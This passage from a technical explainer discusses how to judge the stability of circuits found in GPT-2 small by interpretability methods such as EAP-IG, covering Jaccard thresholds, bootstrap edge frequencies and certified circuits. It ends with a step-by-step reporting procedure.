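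Randomising only some layers or using a partly trained version of the model would give a more demanding comparison, provided the model still shows the behaviour. Random circuits in the trained model are more relevant to the claim that these particular edges matter, while random networks are better suited to testing the claim that a method finds structure only where training has created it.

### Is 0.8 a good threshold for a stable circuit?

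Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. In their own bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on SVA meets this standard, with a one-edge circuit.

The threshold is simple to report, but its strictness depends on circuit size. When two circuits have k edges each and r of them differ, the index is (k − r)/(k + r), which is above 0.8 only if fewer than one edge in nine differs. Two 90-edge circuits can therefore differ in up to nine edges and still pass, but circuits with nine or fewer edges must match exactly. For very large circuits, chance overlap makes the threshold easier to reach.

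The mean can also hide switching between a few distinct circuits, which may be why Méloux and colleagues found several peaks in some of the distributions for GPT-2 small. Although 100 resamples produce 4,950 pairs, these all come from one dataset, so the number of pairs doesn't measure how much data supports the result.

Reporting how often each edge appears is more informative than reporting one average. Méloux and colleagues found 330 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small under varied settings, and only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of them. The edge from MLP 10 to the logits appeared in 91.5% and the edge from head 9.9 to the logits in 83.9%. A researcher could describe those edges with some confidence even though the full circuits differ. Like Parekh's stability scores, these frequencies depend on the settings included and are not probabilities.

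*Certified Circuits* (2026) turns such frequencies into a formal guarantee. It repeatedly deletes random parts of the dataset, reruns a discovery method such as EAP-IG, and certifies the decision about an edge only if it is consistent enough across runs. Otherwise it abstains. The certificates hold with 99.9% confidence, but they concern the stability of the method's decision, so an error that recurs on every subset of the data can also be certified. For language tasks, the paper tunes the deletion rate and the required consistency separately for each task and reports the best configuration, which may overstate the circuits' performance.

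A fixed threshold of 0.8 is therefore best used as a signal to check further. The index is easier to interpret alongside the circuit's size, the number of distinct prompts, the overlap expected by chance and the frequency of each edge.

### A reporting procedure

The following procedure combines these methods for a circuit found with EAP or EAP-IG:

1. State the population of prompts, the corruption, the ablation, the metric and the smallest effect worth reporting.
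2. Divide the prompts into a discovery set and a test set before computing any scores. Keep prompts that share a noun or name in the same set where possible.
3. Score every edge on the discovery set, save the score for each prompt, and select the circuit.
4. Resample the discovery prompts at least 100 times, keeping related prompts together, and repeat the selection from the saved scores. Report how often each edge appears, the distribution of the Jaccard index and the size of the circuits.
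5. Patch each selected edge exactly on the test set. Report its mean effect with an interval corrected for the number of selected edges, and compare the interval with the smallest effect worth reporting.
6. Use random sets of components to put an upper bound on the effects left out.
7. Measure the circuit's faithfulness on the test set, with an interval, and compare it with an empty circuit and with random circuits of the same size.
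8. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings, and report the results separately from the sampling intervals.

For a circuit of 200 edges and 500 test pairs, the exact patching in step 5 takes about 200,000 runs, one clean and one patched for each edge and pair. That is about 0.3% of the runs needed to patch every edge in the model on 1,000 pairs. The entry for one edge, with invented numbers, might read: "Head 9.9 to logits: mean effect −0.42 on 500 new IOI pairs (95% interval −0.50 to −0.34, corrected for 200 edges); selected in 97% of 1,000 resamples; mean effect −0.30 under mean ablation."
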